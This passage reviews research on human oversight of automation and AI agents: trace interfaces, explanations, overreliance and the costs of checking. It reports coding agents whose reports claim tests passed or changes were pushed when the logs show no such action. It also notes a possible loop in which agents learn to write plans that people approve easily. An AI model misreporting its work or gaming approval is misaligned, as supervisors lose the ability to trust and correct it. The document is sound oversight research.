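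In the third experiment, the automation carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant while the operators watched, ready to step in. Extra screens showed the current step, any alerts, and the automation's upcoming and past actions. With these screens, operators detected fewer deviations in the plant, made fewer checks of their own and were no better at dealing with faults. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't follow both the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

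That would be a serious problem for anyone on the loop, because the signs of an error are often in the process and not in the system's account of its actions. Putting the information on the screen the operator already watches might not be enough to fix it, because the third experiment differed from the other two in the kind of automation as well as in the position of the display. Operators may find it harder to follow a system that runs the whole plant than one that controls a single pump.

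## Reviewing and interrupting AI agents

The nuclear operators had trouble following both the plant and the automation that ran it. A person who supervises an AI agent has a similar problem, because the agent may click through dozens of web pages or edit dozens of files and leave a record of every step. In a study of an agent that works in a web browser, eight of the twelve participants wanted to do something else while it ran and review the result afterward.

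### What the supervisor sees and when she can act

That study is the first of three by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. All three used Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft that displays a plan, a list of actions with comments, screenshots and a final report. Users can edit the plan before the run, take over the browser during it, and approve or refuse actions that would be hard to undo. Each kind of trace can reveal different things at different times:

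| | Before an action | During the run | After the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | A missing step or a misread request | A departure from the agreed route | Steps that the agent skipped |
| Action list | The exact command or payment awaiting approval | Repeated failures, or work outside the task | Whether the agent did what its report claims |
| Comments | The stated reason for the next action | An assumption or a change of plan, if they mention it | Where a doubtful figure came from |
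| Screenshots | The details on a form the agent is about to submit | What the web page really shows | Whether the source supports the answer |
| Final report | Not yet available | Not yet available | The claimed result, and perhaps its assumptions |

When an AI agent requests approval, it waits for the supervisor's decision, but during the rest of the run it continues unless she stops it. After the run, she can still reject an answer that nobody has used yet, but if the agent has deleted a file or sent a payment, she can only try to undo it.

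Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls in advance, plan with the agent, watch it in real time and review its work afterwards. They start supervising well before anything goes wrong, but the interviews don't measure how many errors their supervision prevents.

### Hidden assumptions in a ticket price

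In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once with an AI agent and could step in whenever they liked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the people and agent together got 1 of 9 attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 when collecting tuna appetizer recipes from a website, and 10 of 12 when calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

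The family has two adults and two children, aged five and two, and plans four visits a year. If the two-year-old gets in free, then

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + youth ticket) − price of the passes

Suppose that the agent finds an adult price of $40, uses a youth price of $30, and finds that the passes cost $300. (These prices are invented.) It reports a saving of $140. Each row below corrects one assumption behind that answer:

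| What the agent got wrong | Correct tickets (adult, youth) | Correct saving | Where a trace would show it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It estimated the youth price | $40, $20 | $100 | A search that finds no youth price, followed by a calculation that uses one |
| It looked up a weekday, but the family goes at weekends | $45, $35 | $200 | The date in the screenshot of the ticket page |
| It assumed that the family lives outside Washington State | $25, $15 | −$40 | An unticked residency box in the same screenshot |

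At these prices, only the residency assumption affects what the family should do, since the passes would cost residents $40 more than day tickets. That assumption is also the hardest to find in a list of actions, because the agent made it by leaving a box unchanged.

In the actual study, the agent estimated the youth price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Three people saw that prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation. Only two realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Supervisors couldn't have learned to expect this assumption, because the agent consistently assumed the opposite for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page.

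The other tasks had similar problems. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, an omission that a list of actions doesn't show. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which recorded three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two.

These results are evidence about switches, because the agent kept working while people did other things. They show that a person can have a full trace and still miss an error that changes the answer. Since everyone had a trace, we can't tell whether it helped.

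### Checking the process or the result

The full trace was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter views. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation view explained the answer briefly, with links to screenshots. A specification view listed the requirements the answer had to meet, ticked those the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions it had made. For the aquarium, the specification would include a line about residency.

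Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these views to judge finished runs. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

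Participants did best with the specification but also took longest with it. However, each view was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the tasks may explain the differences. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct answer.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the scores. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is weak evidence that the answer is right. In the aquarium task, it is sensible to find the ticket page, read the prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes, but the answer will be wrong if one price is wrong. A flowchart draws attention to the sequence of steps and away from the price. But people also felt lost when they saw only requirements and assumptions, and they went back to the full trace more often with the specification than with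 the other views.

For the third study, the researchers therefore built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the trace. Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with the original trace and four with the new interface. They had about five minutes for each run. The agent used GPT-5, and half of its answers in each set were wrong.

People found errors faster with the new interface (g = −0.65). Here g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. Across all answers the gain in speed was smaller (g = −0.29). Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18), which is a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages make it possible to work out where those two came from:

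| | Original trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught exactly as many errors with the new interface as with the original trace, but when they missed one, they were much more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85). With the original trace, people were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. This matters because supervisors might use how sure they are to decide what to check again.

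The researchers suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. They prepared the new interface by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, that requirement still got a tick.

These results are tentative because the study had only twelve participants. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface might reduce accuracy moderately or improve it a lot. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have evened out the results. Both the second and third studies asked for a verdict on every finished run, so they test reviewing an agent's work more than interrupting it.

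### Faults that pass the tests

Programmers can run tests on an agent's work, which may reduce the need to read its trace. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the tests miss a fault. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent that edited the program directly. Two of the agent's solutions were right, two had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a silent fault that the tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants decided when each program was ready to hand over, so their review was a gate.

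People fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results, or 39%. Most of them did check the agent's work, but the checks often failed to expose the fault:

- In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did some checking beyond the required tests.
- In 40, they checked something that could go wrong in that particular task.
- In 35, their check produced evidence of the fault.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
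- In 26, they then fixed the fault. They fixed another two by other means.

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal this. A participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would see a balance of $50 instead of zero. To think of that test, she has to know how refunds should affect the balance, which is knowledge of the subject rather than the model.

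Confidence was again a poor guide to success. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where they failed to fix a silent fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, though practice may explain part of this. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks revealed the fault and they interpreted the results better.

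A visible failure may also make people more alert, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. If it holds up, people supervising agents that usually succeed may be less likely to catch silent faults.

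The size of the problem depends heavily on the fault. Participants fixed 75% of the silent faults in the refund task but only 8% in another task. The results don't include how often participants damaged correct programs, so d' can't be calculated.

### What the agent's report leaves out

A developer who returns after a run will often start with the agent's own report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with what agents had done in 5,851 real coding sessions, using logs of tool calls. A tool call is a single operation, such as reading a file or running a command. The surrounding software records these calls automatically, so the logs don't depend on the agent's description of its work.

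On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Some omission is inevitable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims.

Claims without a matching action are a more serious problem. One report said that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another said that the agent had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. A third said that the agent had created a request to merge code, but it hadn't. A supervisor can check such claims by looking for a single action instead of reading the whole log. About a third of all claims concerned results, such as "the bug is fixed", and for those she needs to find the action that confirmed the result.

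Nobody knows how common unsupported claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge many of the claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model rated 67% of the 99 claims as supported, while the human coder rated only 36% as supported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's overall rate. The 99 claims weren't a random sample of all claims, so the 36% isn't an estimate for agents' reports in general.

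The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse, since it sorts everything into six types of action and most reports contain few claims. But the result suggests that supervisors should be most careful about relying on a report when the agent has departed from its plan.

Omissions from an agent's report and departures from its plan don't give a supervisor much warning of bad work. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, and departures from the plan didn't predict such changes. The study compared texts and logs but didn't observe anyone reading them, so it doesn't show whether reports or plans help supervisors decide when to approve an agent's actions or interrupt it.

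### Returning to an earlier step

A supervisor who finds a mistake halfway through a run may not want to start again and lose the good work before it. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram and lets the user return to any step, give a new instruction and continue from there. One user had asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent built it in a style he didn't like. He went back to the point just before the building began and told the agent to settle the design with him first. This kept the earlier discussion of what the application should do.

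This makes intervening easier, but the user still has to notice the mistake. To test whether the diagram helps people understand a run, Yan and colleagues gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about recorded traces, half with the diagram and half with an ordinary log. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question with the diagram, compared with 100 with the log.

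That seems to conflict with the flowchart's poor results in the browser study. The results probably differ because the participants had different tasks. Yan and colleagues asked people what had happened in a run, where an error was or what had caused it, and their diagram marks failed actions in red. In the browser study, people had to judge whether an answer was right. An estimated ticket price or an ignored refund doesn't count as a failed action, so it wouldn't appear in red. Good diagrams probably help people diagnose failures that the software has already registered, but there is less reason to expect them to reveal failures it has missed. Participants in the test only answered questions about recordings, so it can't show whether they would have intervened at the right time.

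Yan and colleagues also turned corrections into reusable instructions for later tasks. This slightly raised an agent's success rate on a set of programming problems, from 65% to 68% of attempts. But the corrections came from an automatic checker that detected the agent's failures, so the test skipped the step people find hardest, which is noticing those failures.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

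In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents produce more steps than a person can review, and people who are repeatedly asked for approval learn to approve without looking. People who delegate the work also get less practice in the skills they need to judge it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write plans and summaries that people approve easily, which would weaken supervision further.

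The first part of this argument fits the experiments well. The second is plausible, since better programmers caught more silent faults. But Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often delegated work to AI agents were neither better nor worse at catching them. The study compared 36 people at one point in time, so it can't rule out a slow loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the third part as a possible feedback loop, not an observed one.

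They also describe "approval fatigue" but don't report how often people approve, interrupt or stop agents in ordinary work. Those figures would be useful, though an approval rate, like any measure of agreement, can't show whether people refused the right requests.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better traces will solve the problem, but they point out that using an explanation takes attention and judgement, and that explanations can create false trust. The new browser interface made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors, which supports this caution.

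A second reply is to have agents state their assumptions. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that agents accompany every consequential choice with the condition under which they would have chosen differently. For the aquarium, the record might read: "Used non-resident prices; would use resident prices for a Washington address." The supervisor knows where she lives, so she can check the assumption immediately. Someone else can test the record's accuracy by changing the address and seeing whether the agent's answer changes as predicted. This avoids part of the faithfulness problem, since it tests the agent's behavior rather than its internal process. Lumbroso's examples come mostly from his own projects, and he offers them as illustrations rather than controlled evidence.

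This requires a way to find the assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find consequential choices that an agent didn't tell the user about, and point to evidence that the user can check. An incomplete list could do harm if a supervisor thought it was complete. In the third browser study, people given a list of assumptions still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. Several participants thought such a list would be more useful in daily life than in the study, which seems likely because people know their own circumstances better than an imaginary user's.

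The third reply is to limit in advance what an agent may do without permission, which is a form of anticipatory oversight. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this themselves, together with reviewing related actions in batches, so that people save their attention for decisions that need it. The coding sessions contained 355,942 actions, of which 1,148, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a whole folder. Developers would have faced about 65 requests a session if every action had needed approval, but only about one every five sessions if just those commands had needed it.

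A person can reasonably study one request every five sessions, if it comes with enough information to judge it. Lumbroso notes that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. Limits work only for harms that somebody has foreseen. For example, an agent that multiplies the wrong ticket price by four doesn't break any limit.

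Still, limiting agents may achieve more than helping people get better at correcting them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. The strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well users corrected those actions.

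## Getting supervisors to check what matters

Limits on what an agent may do leave a supervisor with fewer decisions to check, but she still has to check the rest. Explanations have only sometimes helped people do this. Heat maps helped factory workers catch faulty boards, while written rationales often just made people agree with the AI. Researchers have proposed two reasons for the difference. Many explanations don't let a person check the answer, and even when they do, she may not think checking is worth the effort.

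### Can she check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Its example is a maze. If an AI claims there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze herself or take the AI's word for it. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

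A list of the factors behind a defendant's risk score doesn't let the supervisor make this kind of check, so on this account, whether the list is faithful to how the system produced the score hardly matters for a single decision.

A failed check tells her less than a successful one. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other path, so she still has to solve the maze. Suppose that solving it takes time T, following the line takes time V, and the AI is wrong with probability p. With the path, she spends an average of

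V + p × T

If solving takes three minutes, following the line takes 20 seconds and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, then following the line first and solving only when the AI is wrong takes an average of 56 seconds instead of 180. A supervisor on the loop might need less time, because she could hold the output after 20 seconds and leave the solving to someone else.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 results showed the same improvement, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also did better than either alone.

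The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, which is hard to do without being influenced by how each experiment turned out. Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written rationales. Fok and Weld count the rationale as verifiable only in the experiment where it was interactive, which is defensible but not obvious. Their theory also covers only people who make the final decision, so the evidence is about gates.

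### Is checking worth the effort?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) focus on the time and effort it takes to check an AI's answer. A person can accept the answer, do the task herself, or use the explanation to check the answer. She weighs the effort of each option against what she stands to gain, though not necessarily consciously. An explanation will change what she does only if it makes checking worth the effort when it otherwise wouldn't be. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many experiments found no benefit from explanations because using them took about as much effort as doing the task.

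The researchers tested this in five online experiments with 731 people. An AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlights made no difference to how often people accepted wrong exits in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. In 50-by-50 mazes, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. The researchers had expected a benefit in the 25-by-25 mazes too, so they were right that highlights would help in harder mazes but wrong about how hard the mazes had to be.

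The form of the explanation also affected overreliance. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), turn-by-turn directions in words didn't reduce overreliance in mazes of any size, because following them was as much work as solving the maze. The reduction was largest when the line changed colour after it hit a wall. In another experiment, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the reward for a right answer rose. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up some of their pay for the AI's help. They valued the help more in harder mazes and valued the highlighted path more than the directions.

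These experiments show that people will use an explanation if it makes errors easy to find. But the researchers made every wrong path cross a wall, so the explanation always contained proof of the error. Real explanations rarely contain such proof. The rationale for suspending the fruit picker's payment contained three true facts, but nothing as clear as a line through a wall. The participants also worked at a gate, since they had to answer every maze.

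### How much of an explanation people read

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to study trust and found that participants often barely looked at the explanations. The 283 people in the analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. The AI was right about 73% of the time. Some people saw no explanation, and the others saw highlights, a bar chart or text showing how much each fact about the student had counted.

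People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction. This figure makes people look more careless than they were. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that case, which was the easiest of the set, so they had little reason to read on. Some may also have read the instruction and ignored it.

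People generally took about half as long over the AI's suggestion when it matched their own choice. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means a supervisor will give the least scrutiny to errors that look right to her, which are the ones she most needs help catching.

Longer reading didn't mean better checking either. Text explanations took about four times as long to read as a suggestion alone, and they were also the most persuasive. They persuaded people without experience of AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Of those who had been right, 73.3% switched to the AI's wrong answer, and of those who had been wrong, 76.7% switched to its right one. Across all the groups, the figures were 34% and 48%. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the suggestions, which is about what the AI would have scored alone. Spillner and colleagues hadn't planned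 these comparisons, and the task was again a gate.

### Hard decisions and long series

In the mazes, explanations helped only with hard tasks. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse in a study where 200 people read short biographies and chose among five professions. About half saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people without. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and highlights may have made people do worse on the hardest ones.

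The two results are compatible because the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes more work, but anyone who does the work will find the one right exit. A biography is hard when several professions seem plausible, and more effort may not settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues measured this by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

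Here a is the share of people who gave the most common answer, and 0.2 is the share expected from random guessing among five professions. The easiest biography had 92% agreement, for a difficulty of 0.1, and the hardest had about 47%, for a difficulty of 0.66. A person who can't decide whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician has no answer of their own to compare the highlighted words with.

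The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The change with difficulty was significant for how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.039), but not for how often they chose the right profession (p = 0.118). The researchers didn't analyse cases where the AI was right, so the highlights may have made people more suspicious of the AI in easy cases, whether or not it was right. In Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues' *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), 34 people identified objects in blurred images while electrodes recorded their brain activity. They relied on the AI appropriately when the recordings showed low mental workload, but too much when workload was high. Heat maps explaining the AI's answers had no significant effect in either case.

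People might also become careless over a long series of decisions, which would be a flaw in the experiments as well as a problem at work. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues gave 47 people 50 biographies each, with one wrong AI prediction in every block of five. Among those who did them all in one sitting, acceptance of wrong predictions rose from about 47% to 60% in the fitted trends, while the time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

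Other participants did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. This didn't clearly reduce overreliance, perhaps because they found ten separate sessions annoying. The researchers can't tell whether people got tired or came to trust the AI more. Either would be a problem for a supervisor on the loop, who has to keep checking well past 50 cases.

### When a check pays

The two accounts fit into one calculation. If we leave needless interventions aside, a check is worth making when

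error probability × chance that the check reveals the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose that a wrong payment costs an office £500 and that a check takes eight minutes of a supervisor's time, or £4.

| | Error probability | Chance of revealing it | Expected gain | Cost | Does it pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original system | 2% | 60% | £6.00 | £4 | Yes |
| Improved system | 1% | 60% | £3.00 | £4 | No |
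| Improved system, explanation halves the cost | 1% | 60% | £3.00 | £2 | Yes |
| Improved system, explanation halves the cost and the chance of revealing an error | 1% | 30% | £1.50 | £2 | No |

When the system improves, a check that used to be worth making becomes a waste of time. An explanation that makes checking faster can make it worthwhile again. Vasconcelos and colleagues focus mainly on how much effort the check takes, while Fok and Weld focus on the chance that it reveals anything. The last row shows why saving time isn't enough. A fluent rationale may let the supervisor finish in four minutes because she reads it instead of the file, and then she misses errors she would have found in the file.

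### Remedies and their side effects

One remedy is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions, and doctors use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these steps with 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. One group had to click to see the AI's suggestion and explanation, another had to decide before seeing them and could then revise, and the third had to wait 30 seconds for them. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw a note whenever the AI was unsure.

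The forcing steps reduced overreliance, but people still sometimes followed the AI when it was wrong about meals they would have got right alone. They gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. The steps also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so the supervisors who most need prompting to think carefully may benefit least.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the same steps also made people rely less on correct suggestions, so part of the effect may be a general reluctance to accept advice. Spillner and colleagues raise a similar concern about having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. The longer their participants had spent on their own choice, the less willing they were to change it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about half the time.

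These steps work better when a supervisor approves each decision before it takes effect than when she monitors a running system and can stop it. A supervisor who has to judge every output before seeing the system's answer is doing the whole job herself, and a 30-second wait on each of 1,000 outputs would take more than eight hours. She could reasonably judge a small sample before seeing the system's answers, which would also show her how often she and the system disagree.

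A second remedy is to reserve explanations and the supervisor's attention for selected cases. Suppose that 10 of the improved system's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that a warning sign marks 200 outputs, including eight of the wrong ones. If each check costs £4 and has a 60% chance of revealing an error, and each error caught saves £500, checking everything loses £1,000 on average. Explanations that halve the cost of checking turn this into a gain of £1,000. Checking only the 200 marked outputs gains £1,600 even without explanations, which is more than checking everything with them, and adding explanations raises the gain to £2,000.

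The sign that an output needs checking could be based on low confidence or errors on similar past cases. Letting people choose when to see more doesn't seem to be enough, since the students who could open a fuller vehicle display on request were no better at telling right advice from wrong. The main danger is that a supervisor comes to treat unmarked outputs as safe. Two errors remain among the other 800, and the office won't discover that the sign has stopped working unless she also checks some of those 800 at random.

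A third remedy is contrastive explanation, which explains why the system chose one answer over a particular alternative. For the fruit picker, the explanation might be that the system would have paid him if he had held one job instead of three. This directs the supervisor to the fact she can judge. People spend longer on a suggestion that differs from their own, so they may well read an explanation of the difference.

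But the software has to guess which alternative she has in mind or ask her first, and a good argument against her view could lead her to drop a correct objection. The closest evidence comes from the experiment that gave people reasons for and against a factual claim. Seeing both sides reduced overreliance but gave people no advantage over using a search engine. Zhang and colleagues mention a more radical proposal by Miller, in which the AI helps people weigh the possibilities without making a recommendation, so the supervisor would again be the one who decides.

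The fourth remedy is to tell supervisors how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. A typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only ten included a condition with such feedback. The reanalysis compares people who had the AI's help with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and expresses the difference in standard deviations (g):

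| Studies with explanations | Number of results | g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With feedback on outcomes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because people who never find out which outputs were wrong can't learn which odd-looking factors go with errors. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. In one counterexample, participants who read GPT-4o's persuasive explanations saw the right answer after every case, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate.

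Feedback at work is usually slower and more one-sided than in an experiment. A claimant whose payment the office wrongly stops will complain, but one who receives too much may not. A supervisor who learns only from complaints will come to think that the system's main fault is being too strict. Training on old cases with known outcomes avoids this, and planted errors can too. But a training set with many errors may leave her expecting more errors than she will see on the job.

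### What changes over months

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they supervised a learning assistant for a university statistics course. The assistant chatted with 159 students without waiting for approval, and the tutors read anonymised conversations afterwards (asynchronous, on-the-loop oversight). They commented on at least five conversations a week but skipped most of the 2,493 interactions.

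The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and called it "boring" and "like a chore". They also couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything, though the researchers did use them to revise the assistant's instructions once, in the ninth week. The tutors weren't sure what counted as a mistake, either. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. An explanation can't help a supervisor spot errors if nobody has decided what counts as one, and Faas and colleagues conclude that the people running the course had to set that standard.

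In the same week, the researchers added six features to the interface. The tutors liked a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. Seven of the eight tutors felt more competent afterwards, though they remained unsure about their impact. The filter may lead tutors to miss the worst errors, because they valued being able to pick the most stimulating conversations and those errors could be in the dull ones. The study shows how tutors felt about the work, but it had no comparison group and didn't count the errors they caught, so it doesn't show how well they did it.

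Boredom is partly a matter of incentives. The £500 in the calculation is the office's money, and the supervisor may gain nothing by saving it. Suppose the office pays her a bonus for each error she catches. To make a £4 check worth her effort, the bonus must exceed

£4 ÷ (error probability × 0.6)

The bonus is about £333 when 2% of outputs are wrong, £667 at 1% and £6,667 at 0.1%. At 1%, it already exceeds the loss it prevents. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly conclude, in research described by Knowledge at Wharton, that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI improves. An organisation may then rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon see more promise in systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look. A bonus for catching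 errors also encourages needless interventions if it doesn't penalise them.

Supervisors may also check because they feel responsible for what happens. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action. An AI either left all six actions available or narrowed them to four, two or one, and it never removed the right action when there was one. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

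People with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, but responsibility didn't differ among those three groups. The single-option group also made better decisions, since the AI had already made the choice for them. Across all four groups, people refused every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. The drone flew by itself, but a sound told people when to step in, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed the trouble. It also didn't test whether people who feel less responsible watch less carefully. The results do suggest that a developer can remove bad options without making supervisors feel less responsible, provided that they still have a real choice.

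### Matching the explanation to the error

An organisation that wants its explanations to expose errors can start from the errors:

1. List the mistakes the system has made, using appeals, incident reports and a random sample of outputs that experts have checked. Estimate how often each occurs and what it costs.
2. For each mistake, look for an explanation that puts evidence of it next to something the supervisor can judge:

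| Likely error | Explanation that could expose it | What she compares it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or outdated input | Data lineage | What she knows about the case |
| Unsupported claim in a summary | Source link | The linked passage |
| Misread detail in an image | Heat map | The image itself |
| Unusual case that the model handles badly | Similar past cases with their outcomes | The present case |
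| Hidden assumption by an agent | List of assumptions linked to the trace | The task she gave it |

3. If nothing fits, use something other than an explanation, such as a list of required contents for discharge summaries.
4. Time the check with and without the explanation, and work out whether it pays at the real error rate. If it doesn't, look for a warning sign that picks out the riskier outputs, and check only those and a small random sample of the rest.
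5. Tell supervisors what became of the outputs they stopped and of those they let stand.
6. Plant errors of the kind the explanation is supposed to expose, and remove the explanation if supervisors don't catch more of them with it.
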